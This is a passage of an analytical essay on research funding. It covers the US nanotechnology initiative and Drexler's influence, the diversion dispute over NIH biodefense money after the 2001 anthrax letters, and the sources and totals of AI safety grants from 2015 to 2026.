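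Lobbyists had a more direct effect on the bill's text. An earlier version called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and, if so, a timeline and research agenda. The study in the final version covered only "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. Adam Keiper reported in The New Atlantis in 2004 that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for nanotechnology companies, had admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed. The Alliance's president publicly mocked the idea that anyone had conspired to remove it.

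The National Research Council committee that did the study addressed the larger question anyway. It found that Drexler's arguments used accepted scientific knowledge but that many of the key ideas lacked experimental demonstrations. Nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient his factories would be, and the calculations did not yet amount to a research plan. The committee suggested that researchers define basic experimental steps and outline proof-of-principle studies. It considered funding most appropriate for investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory.

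Drexler said the committee had found that research in his direction "deserves support", and Keiper thought this summary fair. It is a little generous, because the committee described the kind of research that would merit money but did not propose a program on molecular manufacturing or suggest a budget for one.

In January 2010 Keiper wrote in the *Wall Street Journal*, in a passage reprinted by The New Atlantis, that no federal nanotechnology money had gone to Drexler's kind of research and that the government had not even funded the exploratory experiments the committee had called for. Jones disputed this in a comment on the post. He wrote that many scientists had tried to perform chemical reactions with scanning tunneling microscopes and that the Initiative had "no doubt" funded some of them. He said the approach had so far proved harder and less useful than people expected.

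Both men could be right. Such experiments test a step that an assembler would need, but a surface physicist can have other reasons to do them, and an agency can fund them without endorsing Drexler's goal. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a lack of government funding holding back molecular nanotechnology* questioned whether a shortage of money explained the lack of experiments. Researchers will win few grants for an idea that gives them few experiments to propose.

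If Drexler's publicity had taken money from chemists, people working on his proposal should have received it. Even on Jones's more generous account, they got little from the government, while chemists were among the Initiative's main beneficiaries. In *California Dreamin'*, the historian Patrick McCray counts the promoters of radical nanotechnology among the "visioneers", his term for people who combined grand visions with detailed engineering studies. Many of them worked largely outside the federal funding system, on money from entrepreneurs, private foundations and curious citizens. Some of those donors might otherwise have supported university chemistry, but people drawn to space colonies and longer lives are not the most likely donors to it.

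### Whether the publicity helped chemists

Drexler believed that his critics had profited from his ideas. In *Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2004) traced these ideas to the physicist Richard Feynman, whose 1959 lecture had imagined tiny factories and the arrangement of individual atoms. Drexler wrote that Feynman's vision had made "nanotechnology" a buzzword, and that a much broader definition then allowed specialists from many fields to "infuse unrelated research with the Feynman mystique". By his account, a "funding coalition" of these specialists feared that public concern would interfere with their grants, so its leaders tried to exclude the original vision from the field.

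Keiper went further in 2004, claiming that the government would not be investing billions if it had known only of the industry's modest aims. He quoted Representative Michael Burgess, who told the House that the country was moving toward "an age of self-replication". So at least one congressman seems to have had something like Drexler's vision in mind. But Burgess spoke in November 2003, nearly four years after Clinton's announcement, so his remarks can't show what persuaded Congress to provide the first $422 million.

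Lane and Kalil remembered making other arguments. They compared nanotechnology with the steam engine and the transistor, and told colleagues that funding it could revive the physical sciences, train young researchers and support research too far from the market for companies to pay for. They also argued that no country had yet secured the lead in the field. They worked with scientists on a list of ambitious goals, which included storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube and detecting tumors too small to see, neither of which requires an assembler.

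The two officials credited Feynman and mentioned self-replicating assemblers only as one of Joy's scenarios that most scientists rejected. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because by 2005 anyone promoting the Initiative had good reason to leave Drexler out. But *Nano-Bio-Genesis*, a history of nanotechnology's growth into big science, gives some outside support to their emphasis on competition. It endorses McCray's view that the Initiative emerged as politicians responded to economic and technological rivals abroad.

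The press coverage came too late to have driven Clinton's decision to back the Initiative. Bennett and Sarewitz counted how often popular newspapers and magazines used the word "nanotechnology". The number rose slowly through the 1990s to 183 in 1999, the year of the decision, then to 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They thought some of the later growth came from universities promoting their research more aggressively as they competed for the new money, in which case the funding led to publicity rather than the other way round.

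Drexler could still have mattered without a large popular audience. His book brought Smalley into the field, and Smalley later campaigned for a national program. Drexler's followers also included successful technology entrepreneurs, and Jones had no doubt that the word "nanotechnology" was widely used because of Drexler. But Jones rejected the popular story that ordinary scientists had simply taken over Drexler's idea. Nanotechnology drew on many established fields, including precision engineering, colloid chemistry, surface science and molecular electronics, and researchers in these fields had their own goals long before anyone offered them nanotechnology money. Britain started a government nanotechnology program in 1988. Replying to Keiper in 2010, Jones estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, and said that the American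 quarrel over Drexler was irrelevant in countries such as China, Korea and Japan.

Drexler probably helped chemists and materials scientists win funding, mainly by giving officials the attractive word "nanotechnology" and inspiring a few influential people. The program is much less likely to have depended on him, because its promoters had economic reasons that would have applied without assemblers, and governments elsewhere were making similar investments. No available figure measures how much of the funding was due to him.

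### New research under a new name

Some of the growth was existing research relabeled as nanotechnology. In Jones's view, once governments put significant money into nanotechnology, scientists in older fields had good reason to align themselves with it, and many could adapt the language they already used. In 2011 he saw no sign that the fields had merged into a single discipline, and he expected them to last longer than the label.

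Bennett and Sarewitz tried to trace the fashion for nanotechnology through the titles of scientific papers and grants. Between 1985 and 1990, the Science Citation Index listed 200 to 400 papers a year with the prefix "nano" in the title. The count jumped from 378 in 1990 to 1,677 in 1991 and reached 23,015 in 2003. National Science Foundation grants with "nano" in the title rose from a few dozen at most in the early 1990s to almost 600 in 2003. They thought the growth was "almost certainly" due in part to scientists relabeling their work for "the latest funding fad", but they also credited new instruments and new kinds of research.

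They attributed the jump in 1991 mostly to federal funders' growing interest. That explanation is doubtful, because a $6 million program that opened in 1991 could hardly have paid for 1,300 more papers that year. Authors may have changed their wording, or the index may have changed how it recorded papers. The prefix also matches unrelated words such as "nanosecond". Like the keyword counts of climate grants, these figures cannot show how much of the research was new.

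The spending records have similar weaknesses. The National Research Council asked agencies to report their nanotechnology spending more consistently so that people could trust the numbers more. It also noted that the total left out some agencies' nanotechnology research, which would make it too small. Relabeling existing research as nanotechnology would make the growth look too large.

Still, some of the money paid for more than existing research under a new name. The Department of Energy was developing five nanoscale research centers, which would each cost $60–80 million to build and about $20 million a year to run. In 2002 the Department of Defense set up an institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with $50 million over five years, to develop lighter and more protective equipment for soldiers. Major facilities and instruments made up 14% of the spending planned for 2006.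 Jones also noticed that physical scientists were putting less value on testing theories and more on making working devices, which he attributed partly to universities' growing interest in patents. So a physicist who adopted the new label might also have changed his research somewhat.

### Losses elsewhere in science

Chemists and physicists as a group gained from the Initiative, but those who did no nanoscale work could still have lost. Lane and Kalil's account of the first budget suggests that this was not the plan. The White House budget office had given each science agency a spending guideline, and Lane, Kalil and their allies promised to fight for increases above it for agencies that proposed more nanoscale research. Any such increase would have been new money by the test used here, since the agency would otherwise have stayed within its guideline.

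Clinton also made the Initiative the centerpiece of a request for nearly $3 billion more for research, including $1 billion for universities. The nanotechnology increase of $225 million was less than a tenth of the total. Lane and Kalil believed that an exciting, specific program had made the whole package easier to sell and so benefited many other disciplines. If they were right, chemists with no interest in nanotechnology may have gained from its popularity. But the two men were defending their own achievement, and a president's request is only a proposal to Congress.

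In 2006, federal research and development spending outside weapons development and new spacecraft fell by 2% after inflation. Nanotechnology is an unlikely cause, because its planned budget was slightly below the previous year's. The National Research Council recommended that new funds for long-term nanotechnology research not come at the expense of other work in the physical sciences and engineering, but it did not report that this had already happened.

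The 2007 request looks more like diversion, but the increase for nanotechnology could explain only about a tenth of the planned fall in research spending. Bush asked for $223 million more for nanotechnology than agencies had planned for 2006, while total federal spending on basic and applied research was to fall by about $2.2 billion. Physics and chemistry would not have been the obvious losers, since Bush also requested a substantial increase for the physical sciences and engineering. The committee expected cuts in other agencies' research to more than offset that increase.

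Losses within a single agency would be harder to detect. Officials told the committee that when one unit of the National Science Foundation liked a nanotechnology proposal but could not afford it, the unit now often passed it to other units. The committee praised this as good coordination, but the practice also gave nanotechnology applicants a second chance at money that other chemists and physicists were competing for. A rejected applicant could not know whether one of those proposals had been funded instead of his.

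## US biodefense research after the 2001 anthrax letters

In the fall of 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. Federal spending on biodefense, protection against germs and toxins used as weapons, rose from $414 million in fiscal 2001 to $7.6 billion in fiscal 2005, according to *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*. (Budget years in this section are fiscal years, which begin the previous October.) From 2003, about $1.5 billion a year went to NIH for research. In 2005 hundreds of microbiologists used NIH grant records to argue that this money had been taken from their own research, while the critics of cryonics and of Drexler never produced comparable figures.

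Biodefense was less speculative than cryonics. Someone had just killed people with anthrax, and although scientists could not ethically infect people to find out whether a new anthrax vaccine worked, they could test it on animals. But nobody had demonstrated that terrorists could cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons* contrasts Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader, who called bioterrorism "the greatest existential threat we have in the world today", with the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg, who thought the danger of a catastrophic attack greatly exaggerated. Alan Pearson, an arms control advocate, pointed out that by early 2005 intelligence officials sounded less certain than before that such attacks were imminent, in a letter reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism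 Defenses* (2005).

Biodefense also had support within government before the alarm. The Clinton administration had begun expanding it in the late 1990s, and NIH's own leaders recommended a large increase after September 11, according to CIDRAP News' *Bush proposes five-fold rise in NIH bioterrorism research for 2003* (2002). The case is therefore weak evidence of how often publicity brings money to a speculative field. It is more useful for studying what happens to scientists in neighboring fields after the money arrives.

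### The microbiologists' letter

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organized an open letter to NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni. Its 758 signers had received NIH grants for research on bacteria and fungi or had served on the committees that judged such grants. *Science* published the letter on March 4, 2005, under the title *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues).

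Ebright searched NIH's public database for grants awarded before and after the policy changed. He sorted them by whether they funded research on likely bioweapons, other disease-causing microbes, or model microorganisms, which biologists study to learn how microbes work in general. The last column below adjusts his counts for the different lengths of the two periods.

| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Reported change | Change in grants per month |
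|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | About fifteenfold | About seventeenfold |
| Model microorganisms | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |

The signers called this a diversion of funds and "a crisis for NIH-supported microbiological research". They wanted new programs for basic microbiology and a definition of biodefense broad enough to include it. They also wanted the same panels to review both kinds of research, so that every proposal would face the same standard.

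The petition's signers also thought the government had its priorities wrong. California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds* quotes Bonnie Bassler, a Princeton microbiologist who signed, contrasting the five anthrax deaths with the vast numbers of people who die every year from malaria, cholera and other infections. Her argument is about where the money should have gone, and it would be just as strong if biodefense had taken no money from bacteriologists.

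### The institute's reply

Nearly all of NIH's biodefense money went to its National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) rejected the accusation two weeks later. It mainly argued that the $1.5 billion added in 2003 was new money. According to the letter, the administration had already decided to spend it on biodefense and would have given it to the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security if not to NIH.

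NIAID also criticized Ebright for comparing periods of unequal length, the first five years and the second only four years and four months. This was a mistake, but correcting it still leaves falls of 32% and 16%.

The complaint about coverage was more serious. Ebright had counted grants from only four of NIH's review panels, the committees of scientists that score grant applications. In 2000, 21 panels reviewed the bacterial physiology research that NIAID funded, and by 2004 the number had grown to 30. His count would miss any funded grants whose applications had moved from his four panels to others. NIAID said that the number of bacterial physiology grants across all the panels had risen sharply after the biodefense money arrived. But it did not separate biodefense grants from the rest, so the total could have risen while grants for other bacteriology fell.

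NIAID added that searching grant summaries is a poor way to find out what scientists study. For example, more summaries mentioned "plague" than there were grants to study the plague bacterium. A scientist with a long-running project on bacterial toxins had good reason to mention plague after 2001, so some of the fifteenfold rise may be existing work described in new terms.

The institute's tables are more informative than its criticisms. The 2005 figures are the budget Congress had approved and an estimate of the grants that budget would fund.

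| NIAID | 2000 | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefense budget | $33 million | $1,162 million | $1,658 million |
| Budget for everything else | $1,744 million | $2,445 million | $2,646 million |
| Biodefense share | 2% | 32% | 39% |
| Non-biodefense project grants | 3,168 | 3,478 | 3,280 |
| Spending on those grants | $1,162 million | $1,483 million | $1,622 million |
| Average per grant | $367,000 | $426,000 | $495,000 |

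Non-biodefense research fell from 98% to 61% of NIAID's budget, but its funding grew by 52% in dollars. NIAID compared this with the non-biodefense budget of NIH as a whole, which grew by 50% over the same years. The comparison is good evidence that NIAID treated its other researchers no worse than other institutes treated theirs. It cannot rule out a loss shared by all the institutes, which would have lowered both figures.

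NIAID spent 9% more on non-biodefense grants in 2005 than in 2003 but funded 198 fewer of them. The average grant cost 16% more, and NIAID attributed the decline to rising costs at a time when its budget was no longer growing quickly. Applicants rejected in 2005 therefore had good reason to think that grants had become scarcer, but they would have been wrong to infer that NIAID had cut spending on non-biodefense research.

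Continued growth in biodefense funding did not cause this squeeze either. The 2003 figure in the table leaves out $371 million for biodefense buildings, which NIH had put in a separate account. With that money included, biodefense funding grew only from about $1.53 billion in 2003 to $1.66 billion in 2005. But biodefense kept its earlier gains while other fields' costs rose.

"Everything else" is also a broad category that includes AIDS, asthma, allergies and organ transplants, so it could have grown by half while basic bacteriology shrank. NIAID listed increases for some subjects between 2000 and 2004, such as 105% for tuberculosis and 63% for staphylococci and enterococci. It gave no dollar amounts for them and no figure for model microorganisms, where Ebright had found the steepest fall.

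Some of the growth came from the biodefense budget itself. NIAID's list of priority agents had more than 50 organisms, including *Salmonella*, influenza and drug-resistant tuberculosis, which also kill people through natural infection. *Salmonella* research grew by 270%, and NIAID credited biodefense money with much of the increase in research on this and similar infections. It also said that the new budget had taken over anthrax and plague studies that general microbiology funds used to support, which freed those funds for research on other microbes. If so, some established researchers gained from biodefense, and part of its recorded growth was existing research that had been reclassified.

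Analysts at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's Center for Biosecurity estimated that the federal government spent $60 billion on biodefense from 2001 to 2011, but only about $12 billion of that went to programs concerned solely with biodefense.

### Where the grants fell

NIH released better data two months after the letter. For a meeting with the critics on May 3, 2005, NIH (2005) prepared slides that traced awards from the panels Ebright had used and from the temporary panels NIH had set up alongside them. The table combines the figures for all these panels.

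| New and renewed grants awarded by | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIAID | 158 | 145 | 156 | 215 | 154 |
| National Institute of General Medical Sciences | 94 | 82 | 87 | 87 | 71 |
| Other institutes | 24 | 28 | 21 | 39 | 17 |
| Total | 276 | 255 | 264 | 341 | 242 |

Between 2000 and 2004 the total fell by 12%. Excluding the temporary panels, it fell by 46%, from 222 to 119, because NIH sent many more applications to those panels from 2003 on. So NIAID was right that counting only a few panels can be badly misleading. The figures cannot confirm or refute Ebright's percentages, because NIH's method did not work for years before 2000, which make up most of his baseline period.

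Awards rose by 29% in 2003, the year the biodefense money arrived, and fell by 29% the next year. The rise is evidence against the idea that biodefense simply took bacteriologists' grants in 2003, though some of that year's extra awards may have been for biodefense. NIH attributed the later decline to the end of rapid growth in its whole budget, and the timing fits that explanation.

Two-thirds of the drop from 2000 to 2004 occurred at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), which funds basic biological research. NIAID's awards hardly changed. This weakens NIAID's defense, because its assurances covered only its own budget, not the funding of scientists who depended on NIGMS, which had little biodefense money to give them. The losses were worst in microbial physiology and genetics, where NIGMS was the main funder. Applications rose slightly, but awards from the panels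 in those fields fell from 119 to 86, and the success rate fell from 32% to 22%.

### Whether the money was new

Whether NIGMS and the other institutes paid for biodefense depends on what Congress would have given NIH without biodefense research. In 1998 Congress had promised to double NIH's budget by 2003. Late in 2001, Bahls wrote in *NIH Budget Tracks Doubling Goal* that nobody expected September 11 to prevent this. NIH's budget was expected to reach about $26 billion in 2003, and Congress planned to pay for bioterrorism research out of the Treasury's surplus.

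The biodefense money counted toward the doubling of NIH's budget. In January 2002 President Bush proposed $27.3 billion for NIH, an increase of $3.7 billion, of which about $1.5 billion was for bioterrorism. Jocelyn Kaiser (2002), in *NIH Budget Reaches Doubling Point*, reported that lobbyists for medical research were pleased with the total but had noticed that institutes not working on bioterrorism or cancer might get increases as low as 8%. Most institutes had been getting about 13% a year. Ruth Kirschstein, NIH's acting director, was satisfied: "as far as I'm concerned, it's a doubling."

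Little of the proposed money was for the kind of research that most of the scientists who signed Ebright's letter did. Kaiser's breakdown lists $580 million for secure laboratories and other facilities, $534 million for developing drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests, and $186 million for clinical studies. Basic research was to get $260 million, about a sixth of the total.

Congress passed the budget in February 2003. NIH's *Appropriations for the National Institutes of Health, Fiscal Year 2003* gives the total as $27.2 billion and describes it as completing the doubling of NIH's budget. NIAID's budget rose by 58% and NIGMS's by 7%. If NIGMS had received its usual increase of about 13%, it would have had about $100 million more that year.

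Besides the $1.5 billion for biodefense, NIH had about $25.7 billion for everything else. Whether other research lost money depends on what Congress would otherwise have done with the biodefense funds.

| NIH's 2003 budget without biodefense | Left for other research in practice | Loss to other research |
|---|---|---|
| $25.7 billion, as NIAID's argument implies | $25.7 billion | None |
| About $26 billion, the total expected in late 2001 | $25.7 billion | About $0.3 billion |
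| $27.2 billion, the full doubling | $25.7 billion | $1.5 billion |

Even if another department would otherwise have received the biodefense money, as NIAID argued, NIH might still have received money for other research. If the Department of Defense had received the biodefense money, Congress would have had to find $1.5 billion elsewhere for NIH or fall short of a promise it had kept for four years. Supporters of medical research would have pressed hard for Congress to find the money.

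The effort to double NIH's budget might have failed. The federal deficit had returned and defense spending was rising, and a lobbyist for medical schools told Kaiser that reaching the doubling under such pressure was "really good news". A stand-in bill that the House used for negotiations in early 2003 had only $26.5 billion for NIH, even with biodefense included. Fear of bioterrorism may have helped raise the total to the promised level.

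Some diversion still seems more likely than none, because the promise came first and had strong support. But even in the worst case in the table, research outside biodefense lost only about 5.5% of the money it would have had in 2003. If spread evenly, that loss is too small to explain falls of 27% or 41% in the number of grants, so either the losses were concentrated in basic bacteriology or most of the decline Ebright measured had other causes.

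One smaller transfer is much better documented. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, had arranged with the White House budget office for an extra $250 million to buy anthrax vaccine. Congress decided that NIH should not be buying vaccine and withdrew the money, but by Fauci's account it did not make clear that the purchase was also canceled, which left him with what he called "an unfunded mandate". He spread the cost, later put at $233 million, over two years, and in 2003 he took half of that year's share from AIDS and other research outside biodefense. If he divided the cost equally between the years, those programs lost about $58 million in 2003, or 2% of their budget. In 2005 NIAID stated that biodefense funds "did not and will not divert resources" from other infectious disease research, without mentioning this transfer.

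### Researchers who moved

Science's *Has biodefense gone overboard?* opens with Patricia Kiley, a young microbiologist at the University of Wisconsin who studied how bacteria sense oxygen. Money for such work was getting scarce, and she was wondering whether to switch to biodefense. Carol Gross, who studied *E. coli* at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and had signed the letter, thought the new money was a powerful and misguided inducement to both established scientists and younger ones struggling to start a career. She told UCSF that she had kept her own grants, but "many excellent scientists have not".

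Asked whether it was worried that researchers were moving into biodefense, NIAID replied that scientists always move into new fields, and that those who took up biodefense were still adding to general knowledge of infection and immunity. It pointed out that influenza researchers had helped study SARS, a new respiratory disease, without harming influenza research. The comparison is weak because SARS was a brief emergency, whereas NIAID paid for biodefense research year after year and trained new scientists to do it.

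The shift toward biodefense appears large in the institute's figures. In 2000, fewer than 3% of its active project grants were for biodefense. In 2004, it awarded 316 biodefense grants, at a success rate of 25.9%, and 845 others, at 23.5%. Those rates imply about 1,200 biodefense applications and 3,600 others, so about a quarter of applications were for biodefense.

NIAID cited the similar success rates as a sign that it was treating both groups fairly. But scientists choose where to apply partly by their chances of winning. If biodefense grants had been much easier to get, more scientists would have applied for them until the advantage shrank. The two rates could therefore have ended up close together even if other microbiologists were worse off than before.

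It is less clear where the biodefense applicants came from. Some must have been anthrax and plague specialists whose existing work was now funded from the biodefense budget, and others were probably new to NIH. NIH told the critics in May that the biodefense money had increased the number of scientists doing bacteriology. If that is right, bacteriology as a whole did not lose people, but research on model microorganisms could have. Myers later found that targeted NIH competitions redirect scientists for only a few years, which suggests that many would have returned to their earlier fields if the money had run out. But NIAID's biodefense funding continued, and a student who trained on anthrax in 2003 had no earlier specialty to return to.

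### What NIH did next

On March 17, 2005, the day NIAID published its reply, 77 scientists employed in NIH's own laboratories sent Zerhouni a second letter that shared the worry about basic research and criticized the agency's priorities. They avoided attributing the problem to biodefense, John Dudley Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency*. Zerhouni agreed to meet the organizers of both letters. Miller also compared the rival figures in *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, written for the magazine The Scientist, and judged that they were "certainly not a clear picture".

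More than 50 microbiologists attended the meeting in May. Ebright later said the attendees had listed missed opportunities in basic microbiology and asked for changes in policy and funding. Meanwhile, NIH replaced the review panels he had studied with a larger set. It said it had planned the reorganization with scientists. The new set included a panel for "Bacterial Biodefense Agents", although the letter had asked NIH to review biodefense and basic microbiology together.

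NIH also held a workshop on basic bacteriology with the American Society for Microbiology, partly because researchers believed that too few people were training in bacterial physiology and genetics. The society's report, *Basic Research on Bacteria*, argued for more of this research. Such a shortage would fit Gross's account of young scientists turning to biodefense, but they might equally have left for human genetics or industry.

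Ebright told Ross (2007), in *MISDIRECTION OF NATIONAL INSTITUTES OF HEALTH RESEARCH PRIORITIES*, that "no substantive policy or funding changes appear to have occurred" and that the letter's complaint was still true. NIAID did reorganize its biodefense research in 2007, putting more emphasis on treatments that would work against many microbes. This brought the program somewhat closer to general microbiology but returned no money to basic research.

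No later study appears to have settled the dispute. A good one would follow the scientists who held grants from Ebright's four panels in 2000 and record what they worked on five years later and who funded it. It would also need a comparison group, such as NIGMS grantees in fields unrelated to bioweapons. If the comparison group's chances of winning a grant fell as much as the bacteriologists' did after 2003, the end of the NIH budget doubling would be the better explanation for the decline.

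## Where the money for AI safety research has come from since 2015

Grants for AI safety research have come mostly from a few wealthy donors, whereas Congress funded the biodefense boom. Microbiologists could measure their losses against a budget that Congress had promised NIH. Donors rarely make such promises, so we have to use their other gifts and their stated reasons to infer what else they would have funded.

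### Elon Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. According to the institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016), the results included a list of research priorities and a $10 million gift from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Galef (2015) confirmed the gift on January 22 in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* and listed some of the press coverage it had already received.

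Publicity about AI risk came before Musk's gift, but he had created some of it himself, so it is unlikely to have persuaded him. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes him giving another reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He meant an open letter whose signers included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology never had such support from researchers in neighboring fields.

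Nearly 300 teams applied for the first grants. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose 37 of them and planned to pay them about $7 million, though its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later record, gives the total as $6.5 million. Musk had limited his share of this round to $6 million. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

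Many of the winners were established academics, including Tom Dietterich, the president of the main professional society for AI researchers, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, a past president. The only independent institute named among the eight projects highlighted in the announcement was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied how to keep superintelligent machines aligned with human values. But one grant of $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the money, was for a new research center under the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes a £1 million grant shared by Bostrom's institute and one at Cambridge. Smaller sums went to independent groups, including $111,757 to the Center for Applied Rationality.

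Some of the projects look like ordinary computer science. Alex Aiken proposed to build software that reasons about probabilities and to prove mathematically that its reasoning is correct. Stefano Ermon wanted faster methods of probabilistic reasoning that also came with guarantees. Open Philanthropy thought it "relatively likely" that some projects would have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most would have. If another funder would have paid for a project, Musk's gift left that funder with money to spend on someone else. So mainstream AI researchers as a group probably gained, even when the grants paid for work that would have been funded anyway.

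The grants were also too small to draw many scientists away from their own research. Expert reviewers favored proposals under $100,000, and the Institute advised finalists accordingly. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that so little money might not justify the effort of applying. Some applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals dropped out between rounds, possibly for this reason. Myers estimated that, at NIH, it takes millions of dollars to change a scientist's direction substantially.

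### The fear that alarm would cut AI funding

Some people worried that talk of catastrophe would hurt AI research as a whole. In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, included "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" among the ten nominees for its annual "Luddite Award" (ITIF, 2015). That nominee won in January 2016 with 27% of a public vote (ITIF, 2016).

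The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* quotes the think tank's president, Robert Atkinson, warning that the campaign against AI "could potentially dry up funding for AI research". He asked which legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race". He predicted that the campaign would taint AI research, but he made an exception for money to control AI, so he also expected safety research to do better than the rest of the field.

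Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied three days after the nominations in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They found it "rather bizarre" that Atkinson had called the people promoting beneficial AI its detractors. The Kurzweil Library noted that ITIF had left out OpenAI, which Musk and others had just founded to advance AI, with commitments of $1 billion. In January, ITIF conceded that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI research as Musk.

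*Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, in ACM Ubiquity, compared the Luddite Awards to the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire gave out monthly from 1975 to 1988, often to mock government-supported research. If publicity can make scientists lose their grants, a senator's ridicule is at least as plausible a cause as Musk's warnings.

Private investors kept funding AI despite the alarm. *Safety Research & Resources*, an undated EA Crux Project wiki page and a weak source, puts venture capital for AI start-ups at $131.5 billion in 2024. But Atkinson was thinking partly of legislators, who answer to frightened voters. Investment might also have grown faster without the alarm, as nanotechnology budgets might have. Still, anyone who thinks the alarm did serious damage has to explain why investors risking their own money ignored it.

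When Open Philanthropy added to Musk's grants, it saw some risk that more attention to the field would lead to counterproductive regulation, but it expected that research would, on balance, make such regulation less likely.

### Open Philanthropy's program

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made AI risk a priority in March 2015, two months after the Puerto Rico conference. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, later recalled that very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the subject when the organization began working on it, and that its grants had felt "highly speculative". Open Philanthropy looks for causes that others neglect, so heavy publicity about AI risk could have been a reason for it to give less.

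At first, Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people to fund. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the example of a student project at Stanford to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave the project $250,000 in 2019, and its first class had five fellows. The program, now called MATS, trains about 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field.

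Much larger sums followed. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million for technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. By September 2026, AI giving was on course to almost triple that year, although Berger had written in March that it might not increase dramatically.

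Most of this growth came after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which put AI constantly in the news. But the reasons Coefficient's staff gave were that better models had made safety experiments more practical and that experts thought transformative AI might arrive sooner than they had expected. Emily Oehlsen, who leads this part of its work, also cited AI companies' revenue and her own daily use of AI. Rapid progress in AI produced both the news coverage and the donors' concern, so the timing doesn't show that the coverage increased the funding.

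### A government program with private money

*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a program of the National Science Foundation (NSF), is the funding source most like a fixed government budget. It offered researchers $20 million over two years, in grants of up to $1.5 million. Applicants had to show how they would establish that a system using machine learning was safe, for instance under conditions absent from its training. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety only by making systems more accurate on standard tasks.

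Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million of the $20 million planned for the program. Open Philanthropy's staff could watch the review process, but NSF chose the winners. NSF issued the call for proposals in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, says the call followed a year of negotiation, so the talks must have begun well before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject.

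NSF later announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million, all at universities or their research arms. One team would stress-test the software of self-driving cars, and another would study electric power systems. A Harvard group would work on mathematical guarantees for generative AI in the "near and long term".

If the other $15 million came out of NSF's existing budget for computer science, it probably went to computer scientists working on safety instead of to others in the field. Some of the recipients would probably have applied to NSF's ordinary programs for similar work, in which case the net loss to other research was less than $15 million. The $5 million gift was money that NSF would not otherwise have had.

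### What AI companies pay for

AI companies give less to outside safety research than their size might suggest. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with help from several philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives the fund's size as just over $10 million. The fund seemed to be closing by November 2026.

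In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". This includes the safety of AI models, but also defenses against biological and cyber threats and work on AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of these grants. In October the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing time, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

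Companies also employ their own safety researchers, whose cost is not included in grant totals. Berger wrote that people Coefficient tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at the big AI companies. At $1 million each, 200 researchers would cost $200 million a year, so internal spending could easily exceed the companies' grants to outsiders.

### Totals for 2025 and 2026

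The most complete list of grants is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for charitable donations. The list, updated on November 1, combines published grants with targets and educated guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to donors | $60 million | $200 million |
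| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation, a fund with many donors | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons, which runs joint grant rounds | None | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |
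| Sum | About $566 million | About $1.85 billion |

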